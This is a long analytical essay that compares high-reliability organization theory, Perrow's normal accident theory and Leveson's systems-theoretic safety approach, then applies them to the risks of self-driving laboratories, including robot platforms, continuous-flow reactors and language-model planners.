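In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted attention from how such organizations are structured to what their people do from moment to moment. They identified five processes, described in Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, that together produce what they called collective mindfulness, a state in which a group notices small differences and can act on them.

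- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat any lapse as information about the health of the whole system, and they treat success as a source of complacency. A sailor who reported losing a tool brought all flying to a halt, and he received a commendation. In the words of Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, people in these organizations "assume that each day will be a bad day".
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. Staff keep several explanations of an event alive and double-check the convenient one. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives the example of a circuit breaker that trips in the cockpit. A mindful pilot assumes that it indicates a real problem with the aircraft before turning to the default explanation.
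- Sensitivity to operations. People work to maintain a shared picture of what is happening, which sailors call "the bubble". The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021) retells the example of a carrier's bos'n, who ran deck operations. He got up an hour early each day to think about how the particular crew members on duty were likely to respond to one another.
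- Commitment to resilience. Staff expect that some errors will get past them, and they prepare to contain these. When a problem appears, people with useful knowledge form a temporary group around it, whatever their departments, and disband when it is over.
- Underspecification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise. Carrier officers settle the next day's flying by arguing in person and over the telephone, each resisting demands that would endanger his own unit. A senior officer gives a direct order only when they reach a rare impasse.

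The processes depend on people being willing to admit mistakes. Weick and his co-authors cite Amy Edmondson's 1996 finding that nursing units with better leaders reported more errors, because their staff were more open about them. A rise in reports can therefore mean an organization is getting safer, and a low number may mean only that people are keeping quiet.

Weick and his co-authors also claim that mindfulness affects both properties in Perrow's theory, because mindful people understand more of a system's complexity and loosen its coupling when they interrupt a process. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, trace the idea to Weick's earlier study of the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which two jumbo jets collided on a runway. Weick argued there that complexity and coupling change with the situation. If so, the same system can belong in different cells of Perrow's chart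 on different days, and a frightened or hurried crew could make it more dangerous than its designers intended.

Schulman (2004), in *General attributes of safe organisations*, distinguishes organizations that focus on making certain events impossible from those that focus on recovery, and says that each approach suits different materials and processes. A nuclear plant must never release radioactive material, whereas a power company expects outages and tries to restore supply quickly.

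### The conditions the researchers named

The researchers saw organizations work this way under certain conditions: clear goals that everyone shares, technology that people understand well, ample money, close outside scrutiny, and mistakes so harmful that learning by trial and error is unacceptable. They never claimed that every organization could do the same.

Carriers met the condition about goals unusually well. One commanding officer described his ship's job as launching aircraft from one end and catching them at the other, and called the rest detail. Money still mattered because readiness requires expensive days at sea, and the researchers warned that "can-do" crews seldom admit they are unready until the situation is serious. The Sustainable Minerals Institute adds that all three organizations faced little direct market pressure. Rochlin's later definition also requires that outsiders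 notice and criticize any decline almost immediately. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has similarly argued that "aggressive, knowledgeable watchers" help such organizations to emerge.

The condition about technology explains why sailors beside sophisticated radar logged its data with grease pencils, and why crews checked the settings of the landing cables mechanically. The Navy wanted new equipment where it would clearly improve both reliability and effectiveness, and resisted it otherwise. Usually a unit had to demonstrate the improvement at sea before others adopted the equipment.

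The idea that these organizations must not learn by trial and error is harder to reconcile with what the researchers saw. When the Navy replaced straight decks with angled ones and propeller aircraft with jets, crews had to work out new procedures at sea because they had no manual and nowhere else to practise. Rochlin and colleagues describe the written rules as a book of historical errors. They also expected the Soviet Navy, then fitting out its first large carrier, to lose lives while learning. The ban on trial and error seems to describe a mature organization, one that learned much of what it knows from earlier accidents. An organization starting with new technology does not have those lessons, however disciplined its staff.

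### Cases chosen for success

Roberts concedes that most research in this field selects on the dependent variable, meaning that researchers begin with organizations they already believe to be reliable. Finding careful training in safe organizations does not explain their safety if such training is just as common in organizations that have had disasters. The Berkeley group did not compare the two. It also observed its organizations over a short period, "at a single slice in time" as the Sustainable Minerals Institute puts it, and did not study how they had become reliable.

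Without comparisons it is hard to know which practices matter. Roberts tells an apocryphal story about an artillery crew in which one soldier always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War recognized the pose of a soldier holding the crew's horses, which were no longer there. Some of the habits that the Berkeley group recorded may have been equally useless. The group also studied units inside larger organizations, and reliability in one unit need not extend to the rest. It studied Pacific Gas and Electric for its power operations, but the company later had the San Bruno gas pipeline explosion, which Roberts lists among recent failures to operate reliably.

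This objection weakens the theory as a guide to making organizations safe, since copying the habits of safe organizations may not reproduce their safety. It does less to weaken the more modest claim that long periods of safe operation are possible, because one well-documented case is enough to show this.

### A class that is hard to define

Hopkins examined the definition of a high-reliability organization in a 2007 paper. Roberts had proposed in 1990 that an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the count depends on what one regards as an opportunity to fail. A bus company might qualify if each journey counts as one. Later definitions are looser. Weick (2007) describes organizations with "fewer than their fair share" of major incidents, which leaves open what a fair share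 would be. HSE's *High reliability organisations*, a literature review for the British safety regulator, refers to almost error-free performance.

Defining high-reliability organizations by their safety records also means that no disaster can count against the theory, because an organization that has one no longer qualifies. Rochlin's six criteria from 1993 avoid this problem because they mostly concern the demands on an organization. Society requires it to be both safe and productive, it cannot easily trade one for the other, and it must manage complex technology in real time. An organization can handle these demands badly and still qualify, so researchers can test whether qualifying organizations that follow the recommended practices have fewer accidents than those that don't. Few seem to have done so. A search of nearly 1,500 papers, cited by the Sustainable Minerals Institute, found little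 about putting the theory into practice and even less about success over time, and the evidence from hospitals that have tried to apply it is weak.

Hopkins has called high-reliability organizations "very elusive creatures" that belong more to theory than to the real world. In *Issues in safety science*, he also describes Perrow's normal accident theory as problematic, along with resilience engineering, a newer approach that studies how people adapt successfully.

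### Perrow's and Sagan's replies

Perrow and his supporters can accept nearly everything the Berkeley group observed and still argue that careful people may delay a system accident without making it impossible. Perrow also attributes part of air traffic control's safety record to its separation rules, and the systems engineers discussed in the next section doubt that air traffic control was ever tightly coupled. Aircraft carriers are a better case for high-reliability theory because they operate much closer to their limits. But even there, Rochlin and colleagues note that carrying fewer aircraft and parts would make moving aircraft considerably less dangerous, a danger the Navy accepts in exchange for fighting power.

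Sagan based his reply on the poor learning he found in nuclear command. Haavik and colleagues report that he considered the two theories incompatible, while La Porte and Rochlin thought they complemented each other. In their view, normal accidents do happen for the reasons Perrow described, but less often than those reasons would suggest, and high-reliability theory explains why.

This compromise is hard to test because Perrow never predicted how often accidents should happen. Without an expected rate, nobody can measure how far the actual rate falls below it, and each side can claim almost any accident record as support. Haavik and colleagues say that the debate faded into deadlock. Comparing organizations that run similar equipment in different ways would make the debate easier to settle, and the spread of self-driving laboratories may eventually allow such comparisons.

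### Predictions for a closed-loop laboratory

The predictions below extend the Berkeley researchers' argument to self-driving laboratories, which the researchers did not study. These predictions apply only to laboratories that come reasonably close to meeting the researchers' conditions.

1. Laboratories with nearly identical robots and software will have very different safety records, and the differences will follow how their staff work. If the records instead follow the layout of the equipment, whoever runs it, that favours Perrow.
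2. The laboratories that report the most small faults, such as a drifting sensor or a vial in the wrong rack, will have fewer serious accidents. Their reports will probably increase at first when management improves.
3. Accidents will be less common where anyone present, including the newest technician, can stop a run without asking the remote scientist and without blame for a false alarm. Many of these stops will turn out to have been unnecessary.
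4. Trouble will cluster after breaks in practice, for example when a laboratory reopens after a refit, replaces several experienced people at once, or cuts short its trials of a new instrument.
5. Staff who only watch a dashboard will slowly lose the ability to step in. Laboratories that keep people practising manual work and rehearsing recoveries will contain faults that do more damage elsewhere.
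6. Checks will catch wrong commands when they draw on different information, such as a camera, a balance and a person who knows the chemistry. Several programs that read the same faulty sensor will add little.
7. Running the loop faster need not cause more accidents, provided that the laboratory has spare people and equipment and that decisions pass to those who understand the problem. Perrow's theory predicts the opposite.
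8. Safety will decline when money tightens, when a commercial deadline displaces the shared goal, or when outside inspectors lose interest, even if the equipment stays the same.
9. Reliability will be highest inside a well-tested operational design domain. It will fall when the planner moves into materials or conditions that nobody understands well, because experience is then a poor guide for the people in charge.

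## The systems-engineering objection to both theories

Perrow rated whole industries on his chart, and the Berkeley researchers drew their lessons from air traffic control and carrier aviation as a whole. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, thinks both sides chose the wrong unit of analysis. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that designs within one industry vary too much to share a rating, and that risk depends on the features engineers chose for a particular system.

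### The chart and the accident record

Leveson and her co-authors argue that if Perrow's chart were right, industries in its complex and tightly coupled cell should have more accidents than the others. Several do not. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining, which Perrow counted as loosely coupled, has historically been very dangerous. They say the same of many factories, citing oil refineries and chemical plants.

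This comparison is weaker than it looks. Perrow's chart separates chemical plants from "most manufacturing" and puts them in the dangerous cell, so their poor record fits his theory. He was also predicting system accidents, whereas he says mines and factories mostly have preventable component failure accidents. A proper test would count only system accidents, but accident statistics rarely separate them out. Nuclear weapons and aviation are still a fair challenge to his theory.

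The chart also ignores what an accident would do. Engineers define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences, and Leveson and colleagues say that Perrow classified systems by likelihood alone. He thought that processes which transform materials are especially prone to accidents, and then had to explain why bakeries are not dangerous. His answer was that their interactions are linear. Theirs is that a bakery could have a thoroughly tangled design and still be safe, because it handles little that can explode or poison anyone. (Flour dust does sometimes explode, so bakeries are not the ideal example.)

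Perrow knew that complexity alone does not make a system dangerous. His encyclopedia article lists what a catastrophe needs besides failures, such as a large quantity of toxic material and people nearby who have had no warning. He cites a government count of 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the potential of Bhopal but lacked the other conditions. The chart leaves these conditions out, so two self-driving laboratories with identical robots and software would occupy the same spot on it even if one mixed food dyes and the other mixed flammable battery electrolytes.

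Perrow had doubts about his own ratings. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he had possibly "inferred from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents" how complex and coupled each system was. If air traffic control caused few accidents, for example, he may have reasoned that it "must" be loosely coupled and then looked for evidence. He saw no way to avoid this because he had built the scheme from the same cases. He said that a real test would need more rigorous concepts and would have to use systems he had not examined.

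This concession seems to conflict with the complaint about accident records, because ratings that Perrow drew from the record should match it. The two objections can both hold only because Perrow was thinking of system accidents, while his critics count accidents of every kind. The circularity seems the more serious problem, because it means that the chart's agreement with Perrow's own cases is little evidence for his theory.

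### How designers loosened air traffic control

Air traffic control best illustrates the argument about designs. Its planners divided the airspace into sectors that hardly interact and limited the ways one controller can hand an aircraft to the next. Wide spacing between aircraft gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Different kinds of flights use separate airspace, and onboard devices warn pilots who come too close to another aircraft or the ground. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the system is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled.

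Perrow says much the same about air traffic control, so this case mainly weakens the claim that good organization can make a tightly coupled system safe. The critics say that aircraft carriers also had slack when the Berkeley group studied them, since in peacetime a ship can delay or divert its aircraft. A defender of high-reliability theory could answer that spacing rules loosen a system only while controllers follow them, which takes training and discipline. That seems right, but it means that good organization supports a safe design rather than replacing it.

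Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also argue, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, that by the Berkeley group's own description, the organizations it studied were never complex in Perrow's sense. La Porte and Consolini described them as working with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which operators of interactively complex systems lack. The Space Shuttle was at the other extreme. It had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and it flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

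Leveson and colleagues also argue that letting the lowest-ranking sailor stop a landing works because breaking off a landing at sea nearly always leaves everyone in a safe state, with little other traffic around. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. In a laboratory, stopping a robot arm is nearly always safe, but cutting the power to a reaction that needs cooling may make it run away. Whether it is safe to let the newest technician stop any run therefore depends on whether the designers gave each step a safe state to stop in.

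Some of the coupling in a system is physically unavoidable, and the rest comes from design choices. Leveson and colleagues suspect that Perrow mistook the properties of one basic reactor design for those of nuclear power in general, because that design dominated the American industry. Engineers often choose tightly coupled, complex designs because they are more efficient. In a battery laboratory, staff can't pause a lithium cell that has begun to overheat, but people decide how many cells share a cabinet.

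### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Leveson and colleagues argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety, though a part can meet its specification and still cause harm, as when a hot plate heats on command and ignites solvent vapour. They note that reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. Their clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 even though every part worked correctly. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

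A laboratory could have the same kind of accident with a robot that empties used vials into a waste bottle and never spills a drop. If the planner alternates one week between recipes that use nitric acid and recipes that use alcohol, the robot empties both into the same bottle, where they react, give off gas and burst it. A more reliable robot would not have prevented this. A liquid handler that drops one vial in fifty, but only ever handles salt water over a tray, is unreliable but quite safe. Reliability and safety can also conflict, since a cut-out that trips at the slightest excess temperature makes a heater safer but ruins many runs.

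The charge of confusing reliability with safety fits Perrow fairly well, since he defined system accidents as interactions between failures. With the Berkeley group, it is partly a dispute about wording, because they counted a collision on deck as a lapse in reliability and so mostly used "reliability" to mean safe operation. The distinction still matters to a laboratory manager, because maintenance and better instruments would not have saved the waste bottle.

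### Safety as a control problem

Engineers have usually explained accidents as chains of events. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of water that gets into a tank and corrodes it until the weakened metal gives way under pressure. Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) sets out an alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in full. STAMP treats safety as a set of constraints on how a system may behave, for example that the power must never be on while the access door is open. Controllers enforce the constraints by issuing commands and monitoring feedback. A controller can be a person, a program or a whole organization, and each needs a process model, which is a representation of the state of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

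She illustrates this with a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave everything as it was after any fault. A signal reported low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Apart from the low oil, nothing had gone wrong with any component, and leaving everything unchanged after a fault is usually sensible. A laboratory scheduler that pauses everything after an error could leave a vial on a hot block in the same way.

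System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson built on this model. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, the commands they send and the readings they receive, and ask how each command could be unsafe and what might cause a controller to give an unsafe command.

Suppose a closed-loop laboratory seals 5 millilitres of a mixture in a vial and stirs it at 80 °C for half an hour. The planner chooses the mixture and the temperature. The scheduler decides when a robot puts the vial on a heated block and takes it off, and a heater controller adjusts the power according to a temperature probe in the block. The hazard is a sealed vial hot enough to burst, so the constraint is that the liquid must stay below the temperature at which its vapour would break the glass.

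| How the heating command can be unsafe | Example in this step |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the step needs it | The block stays cold, and the robot discards a vial of still reactive material as if it were spent |
| A controller gives it when heating is dangerous | The planner has chosen a solvent that boils at 35 °C |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Heating starts before the stirrer, and the liquid at the bottom overheats |
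| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot is late, and the vial stays on the block for two hours |

Analysts then look for causes. If the probe has slipped out of the block, it reads 25 °C and the heater controller supplies full power, which would be correct for a cold block. If the software logs the requested temperature and the vial survives, the planner also receives a result wrongly labeled 80 °C and may choose similar mixtures for the next round. One remedy is a rule that cuts the power if the reading does not rise within a minute of the heater switching on.

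Designers can also enforce the constraint without software. If a block receives P watts from its heater and q watts from the reaction, and loses h watts for each degree above room temperature, it settles at T = T_room + (P + q)/h. If h is 0.1, the room is at 20 °C and the reaction produces no heat, a 20-watt heater could take the block to 220 °C, but a 6-watt heater cannot take it past 80 °C, whatever the probe reads. The block warms more slowly with the smaller heater, so the laboratory gets through fewer experiments. The smaller heater also gives less protection when the reaction produces heat, since each watt from the reaction adds ten degrees. Leveson thinks that such physical limits once disciplined engineers, and that software, which has none, makes it easy to build systems nobody fully understands.

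This approach answers Perrow's point that nobody can list every dangerous combination of failures. Dulac and colleagues note that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting all the ways it might sink. Similarly, a small heater protects against every combination of faults that would leave it stuck on. But this works only for hazards that somebody has identified. A laboratory that makes new mixtures may not know which of them decompose or at what temperature, and then the analysts have no number to put in the constraint.

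Evidence that the method prevents accidents is thin. Leveson and colleagues list applications that include the management of the Space Shuttle programme and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital. In their model of NASA's plan to return to the Moon, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because of extra rework, and made the design much less safe. This is a useful warning for anyone hurrying a laboratory into service, but it comes from the proponents' own model. As they describe these projects, none compared accident rates with and without the method.

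### Measuring complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory does not depend on rating industries. He thought of complexity and coupling as matters of degree, and he wanted the most dangerous systems abandoned, scaled back or redesigned to be more linear and more loosely coupled. In his encyclopedia article, he accepts that people may in time make nuclear plants highly reliable, and complains that pools of spent fuel sit on top of reactors without any engineering need. *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes Leveson as addressing the same features as Perrow but with more confidence in engineering and organizational remedies, which seems about right.

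Perrow lacked a way to measure his variables. Frederick Wolf, whom Perrow cites for his work with Eli Berniker, devised one for oil refineries, and Sammarco describes it in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Wolf modelled each refinery as a set of process units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes meet or where operators control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of the largest number of states the plant could be in. Such numbers grow quickly, since even twenty valves, each either open or shut, allow about a million arrangements. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

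Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries in the United States from 1993 to 1997 and found a relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (p = 0.01). He suggests that tight coupling can come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself. A laboratory manager who cuts spare staff and idle time could likewise tighten the coupling without rearranging any instruments.

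These results support Perrow, with reservations. Wolf built his index partly from the number of units and pipes, and a refinery with more pipes has more places that can leak, so size alone may explain part of the link. An accidental release also need not be a system accident, and Sammarco points out that Wolf's index applies only to refineries. Still, Perrow's chart would show the whole industry as one point, while its plants differed considerably in complexity and in their records, as we would expect from Leveson's objection.

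Sammarco, who worked on mining safety for the American government, measured the complexity of a single design, a computerized lighting system. He graphed which of its variables depended on which others and took fifteen measures from the graph, including the number of independent paths through it and the number of connections leaving a node, which indicates how many other parts would be affected if that node failed. Thirty-two people then operated simulations of a more complex and a simpler version, half of them starting with each. They found the more complex version harder to predict, observe and use, and five of the fifteen measures correlated with their ratings. The study recorded opinions rather than accidents and did not examine coupling, but engineers can take such measurements from a list of requirements before they build anything.

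Tests like these are important because part of Perrow's theory may be impossible to disprove. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a record without a normal accident can't rule out a future one. But researchers can test whether more complex and more tightly coupled designs have more accidents, which is mainly what someone planning a laboratory needs to know.

The name "self-driving laboratory" is therefore a poor guide to risk. Two laboratories might own the same furnace, robot arm and planning software, but in one the scheduler starts the next batch as soon as a reading arrives and every experiment draws on a single solvent line, while in the other each batch waits until someone has looked at the last result and the solvent lines are separate. To place either laboratory on Perrow's chart, someone would have to count the parts that experiments share, measure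 how long a fault takes to cause harm, and check what each controller can measure.

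## Are self-driving laboratories complex and tightly coupled?

Engineers who build self-driving laboratories already use some of Perrow's vocabulary. Wu and colleagues, mostly at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that current designs often assume near-perfect automation and rely on "tightly coupled" hardware and software. They mean robot arms whose programs depend on precise fixtures and on every object being in a predefined place. Yang and colleagues use the same term for the Michigan battery laboratory's old scripts, which tied an experiment's purpose to device-specific commands.

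In this usage, two parts are tightly coupled when nobody can change one without changing the other. Perrow meant that a disturbance spreads before anyone has time to stop it, and a system can be tightly coupled in one sense but not the other. Suppose someone moves a vial rack by five millimetres and the arm's gripper closes on air. The rack and the program are tightly coupled in the engineers' sense. In Perrow's sense, they are loosely coupled if the arm stops and the samples can wait until morning, but tightly coupled if one of those samples is on a hot plate. The Livermore statement is therefore good evidence that these laboratories are rigid, but weaker evidence that they leave people no time to intervene. It also comes from the introduction to a paper that proposes a remedy, in which a person takes over the robot arm remotely, and does not measure coupling.

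### Three designs

The answer depends on how engineers have built the laboratory, and three designs cover much of the range.

In a fixed robot-arm platform, such as the compact thin-film platform Ada, one arm carries every sample between the instruments around it. *Reconfigurability* (2025), a page on which the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks promotes its own alternative, describes engineers spending months fitting as many devices as possible around the arm. Any later change may mean taking the system apart. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot failures in chemical laboratories, notes that experiments follow strict protocols with irreversible steps. A robot that tips powder into the wrong vial cannot undo the mistake, and it may not detect it either. *PREVENT* (2025), which proposes a way for mobile robots to check for risks before they act, warns that a dropped or missing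 vial can go unnoticed.

Ginkgo's own design splits the work among modular carts. Each cart holds an instrument and has its own robot arm, a section of track that passes samples to the next cart, and connections for power, air and data. In *Lab automation, LEGO style* (Buntz, 2025), a Ginkgo manager claims that staff can add a cart in about ten minutes. Ginkgo says more than a hundred units can join into one system. Ginkgo Automation's *End-to-end Lab Automation Solutions* describes scheduling software that interleaves the protocols of several users on the same carts, and Ginkgo Bioworks advertises redundant carts, which can stand in for each other. Nearly all of this information comes from Ginkgo, which sells the system.

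A continuous-flow reactor needs no robot arm or vials. Pumps push the ingredients through a narrow heated tube, an instrument measures what comes out, and the planner changes the flow rates and temperature for the next experiment. A tube ten metres long with an inner diameter of one millimetre holds about 8 millilitres, so at one millilitre a minute the liquid spends roughly eight minutes in it. The closest entry on Perrow's chart is "some continuous processing", which he rated linear and tightly coupled, giving drugs and bread as examples.

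### The marks of complexity, one by one

The table applies Perrow's criteria for interactive complexity to each design. Where a cell names a source, its facts come from that source. Every "yes" or "partly" and all other judgements are inferences from how such equipment generally works.

| Mark of complexity | Fixed robot-arm platform | Modular facility | Continuous-flow reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
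| Unrelated parts sit close together | Yes: Ginkgo describes devices packed around one arm | Partly: carts separate the instruments | Partly: pumps, heater and electronics share a bench |
| One part serves several others | Yes: the arm serves everything | Partly: Buntz reports an arm for each cart, but carts share a track and a scheduler | Yes: the same pumps and bottles serve every experiment |
| Subsystems are interconnected | Yes: Wu and colleagues describe faults that cascade | Partly: Ginkgo describes independent units under system-wide coordination | Little: each stage feeds only the next |
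| Substitutes are limited | Yes: King says that replacing one instrument may mean rewriting the workflow | No: Ginkgo Bioworks sells redundant carts | Yes: a spare pump helps only if someone has plumbed it in |
| Unfamiliar feedback loops | Yes, through the planner | Yes, through the planner | Yes, through the planner and through reaction heat |
| Many controls that affect each other | Partly: one arm does one thing at a time | Yes: Ginkgo Automation interleaves several users' protocols | Partly: there are few controls, but flow rate changes both heating time and mixing |
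| Indirect information | Yes: *PREVENT* describes dropped vials that go unnoticed | Partly: Ginkgo offers cameras for remote troubleshooting | Yes: an outlet probe cannot show the inside of the tube |
| Limited understanding of the process | Depends on the chemistry | Depends on the chemistry | Depends on the chemistry |

All three designs have the feedback loop through the planner because that loop makes a laboratory self-driving. Without it, the fixed platform would be an ordinary automated workstation, which Perrow would probably have put near the assembly lines. The last row is also less neutral than it looks, because people build these laboratories to investigate things that nobody yet understands.

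The staff may understand less than they would in an ordinary laboratory. *Chemist Eye* (2025), a paper on a safety-monitoring system from the University of Liverpool, notes that self-driving laboratories often involve engineers and computer scientists who lack a chemist's background in safety.

### Shared bottles, shared software and indirect readings

A fixed platform might draw solvent from one bottle all night. If the cap is loose, the solvent will slowly absorb water from the air, and each reaction will yield a little less than the last. If the planner happens to be raising the amount of one ingredient during the same hours, its model will associate the falling yield with that ingredient and steer away from it. In the morning, the scientist will find a plausible but misleading chart suggesting that the ingredient lowers yield. Only the cap has failed, but the shared bottle carries its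 effect to every reaction. Perrow listed this kind of common-mode connection as a mark of complexity.

Software drivers create the same kind of link between laboratories. King notes that a laboratory assembled from five instruments may need five interfaces and custom code to join them, and that a defect in shared software could make several laboratories reproduce the same false result. Scientists usually take agreement between laboratories as strong evidence, but if all of them run the same faulty driver, their agreement shows only that the driver produces the same error each time. Perrow thought his theory suited single systems better than networks, but a shared driver is a common-mode connection within a network of laboratories.

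The effect of indirect information is easiest to see in the way King writes a measurement:

z = g(q, s, e) + ε

Here z is the instrument's signal, q is the true quantity, s is the instrument's state, e is the environment and ε is the remaining error. The planner receives z but needs q. If the software treats s and e as constant, any drift in the instrument or the room will look like a change in the material. Repeating the measurement averages out ε but does not remove the error from s, so ten readings from a drifting instrument can agree closely and all be wrong. King recommends measuring again with a different instrument or a method based on a different physical principle.

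King gives the example of a robot that is instructed to dispense 100 microlitres but dispenses a different amount because its calibration has drifted, a tip is blocked or the liquid has evaporated. A log that records only the command will show 100 microlitres. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had the same flaw, because it showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position. King wants every automated action to return evidence that it took place.

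Robots also lack some human senses. *PREVENT* explains that the laser rangefinders and force sensors on mobile robots do not detect vials on the floor, contaminated gloves or spills. *Chemist Eye* warns that mobile robots might keep working during a fire unless someone shuts them down by hand. These failures are easy enough to understand on their own, but they become complex when they affect something else, for example when solvent vapour from a spill reaches a sensor two benches away and the planner receives an odd reading from an instrument that is working properly.

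### Planners that propose sequences nobody has tried

Most planners choose numerical values. King observes that many self-driving laboratories select temperatures, concentrations or compositions within a space that people have defined, and that their actions come from a small, stereotyped set. A planner of this kind produces unfamiliar recipes but always runs the same steps, so staff who have watched earlier experiments can roughly predict how later ones will go. This considerably limits interactive complexity.

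Planners based on large language models can also choose the steps. King describes Coscientist, a 2023 system in which a language model planned chemical syntheses, read technical documentation and wrote the code that ran the robots. If a laboratory permits 12 operations, a six-step protocol has 12⁶ possible sequences, or about three million. Staff may have seen a few hundred of them. Nearly all the rest are harmless or pointless, as Perrow said of combinations of valves.

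King warns that a planner may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence. Labs routinely clean lines with bleach, and many protocols pump acid through them, but doing one straight after the other releases chlorine gas. A list of forbidden operations would not prevent this, because neither operation is forbidden. Software that examines the whole protocol might, but it brings problems of its own. *Safe-SDL* calls the underlying weakness the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", the distance between a language model's fluency and its understanding of the physical world.

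King also says that such systems generally recombine procedures already described in documentation or in their training data. This is somewhat reassuring about the individual steps but less so about their sequence, because interactive complexity arises from new combinations of familiar parts. The accidents Perrow studied rarely involved a part that nobody had seen before.

Whether the gap matters depends on the materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a trial in which Ginkgo connected an OpenAI agent to its robotic laboratory. The agent searched for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells, over several rounds and more than 36,000 reactions. Ginkgo and OpenAI reported costs 40 percent below a published benchmark. An unexpected interaction in this trial would mostly have wasted plates. The trial shows that language models can already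 direct experiments on this scale, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform with materials that burn or explode.

### How quickly a fault becomes harm

In practice, a step is tightly coupled if a fault causes harm before people or equipment can detect it and act. If the fault takes time t_h to cause harm, and people or equipment take t_d to detect it and t_a to act, the step has slack only when t_d + t_a is less than t_h. Perrow did not give this formula, but it captures most of what his marks of tight coupling have in common. The three designs compare on these marks as follows, with sources and inferences labelled as before.

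| Mark of tight coupling | Fixed robot-arm platform | Modular facility | Continuous-flow reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps cannot wait | Only for hot or unstable samples | Only for perishable samples, such as living cells | Yes: liquid keeps arriving |
| The steps have one possible order | Yes within an experiment: *LabRobFail* describes strict protocols | Partly: the order is fixed within a protocol, but Ginkgo Automation interleaves different ones | Yes: the tubing fixes the order |
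| Only one method reaches the goal | Yes: one arm, one set of devices | Partly: samples can take another route | Yes |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or people | Partly: samples can queue, but nobody is there at night | Partly: Ginkgo Automation schedules for maximum use of instruments | Yes: the tube holds a few minutes' worth |
| The only buffers and substitutes are planned ones | Yes: objects must stand where the program places them | Partly: Buntz reports that a new cart takes about ten minutes to add | Yes |

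These ratings leave out an important difference in speed among the processes running at once in a single laboratory. Robot motion takes seconds, reaction heat builds up over minutes, and the learning loop takes hours.

A robot arm moving at half a metre a second covers ten centimetres in a fifth of a second, which is less time than a bystander needs to reach a stop button. King argues that distant computers respond too slowly to control such movements, and wants local hardware that responds in under a millisecond. By the formula this is very tight coupling, but it is also quite linear. It is easy to understand what happens when an arm hits a rack, the damage extends about as far as the arm can reach, and stopping the arm is nearly always safe. Perrow would have treated these collisions much as he treated the crane above the boiler.

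Heat is more dangerous, because a reaction that releases heat speeds up as it warms. As a rule of thumb, its rate doubles with every 10 °C. By that rule, warming from 80 to 110 °C makes the reaction produce heat eight times as fast. The vessel's heat loss to a 20 °C room rises only by half, because the temperature difference grows from 60 to 90 degrees. Once heat production exceeds heat loss, the mixture warms itself, and switching off the heater no longer stops the warming.

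The learning loop seems loosely coupled by comparison. Twenty minutes or more may pass between one result and the next experiment, which is plenty of time for a person to spot a suspicious result, if someone is there to check.

### One night in an invented laboratory

Suppose a fixed platform runs unattended from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., doing one experiment every 20 minutes for a total of 48. During the fifth experiment, at about 6:30 p.m., the balance that weighs the powders starts to read 20 percent low.

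In an overnight run, the first four results are sound, but the fifth is wrong, and the planner uses it to help choose the sixth experiment. By morning the laboratory has run 43 more experiments, all chosen using bad data and all producing more of it. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that one false observation can distort later decisions. If someone had checked every hour that the recorded weights matched the powder actually used, the same fault would have spoiled about three experiments. The equipment is the same in both cases, so how tightly coupled the learning loop is depends on the staffing as much as on the machines.

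So far the laboratory has lost a night's work, but the balance can also cause physical harm, because the dispenser adds powder until the display shows the target. If the display shows 80 milligrams when the vial contains 100, a request for 100 delivers 125. Suppose the powder makes the reaction faster and hotter, so people have capped it at 200 milligrams. If more powder gives better results, the planner will raise the amount towards the cap over the following hours. At the cap, the vial will contain 250 milligrams, and the laboratory will be outside its operational design domain even though every command was within it.

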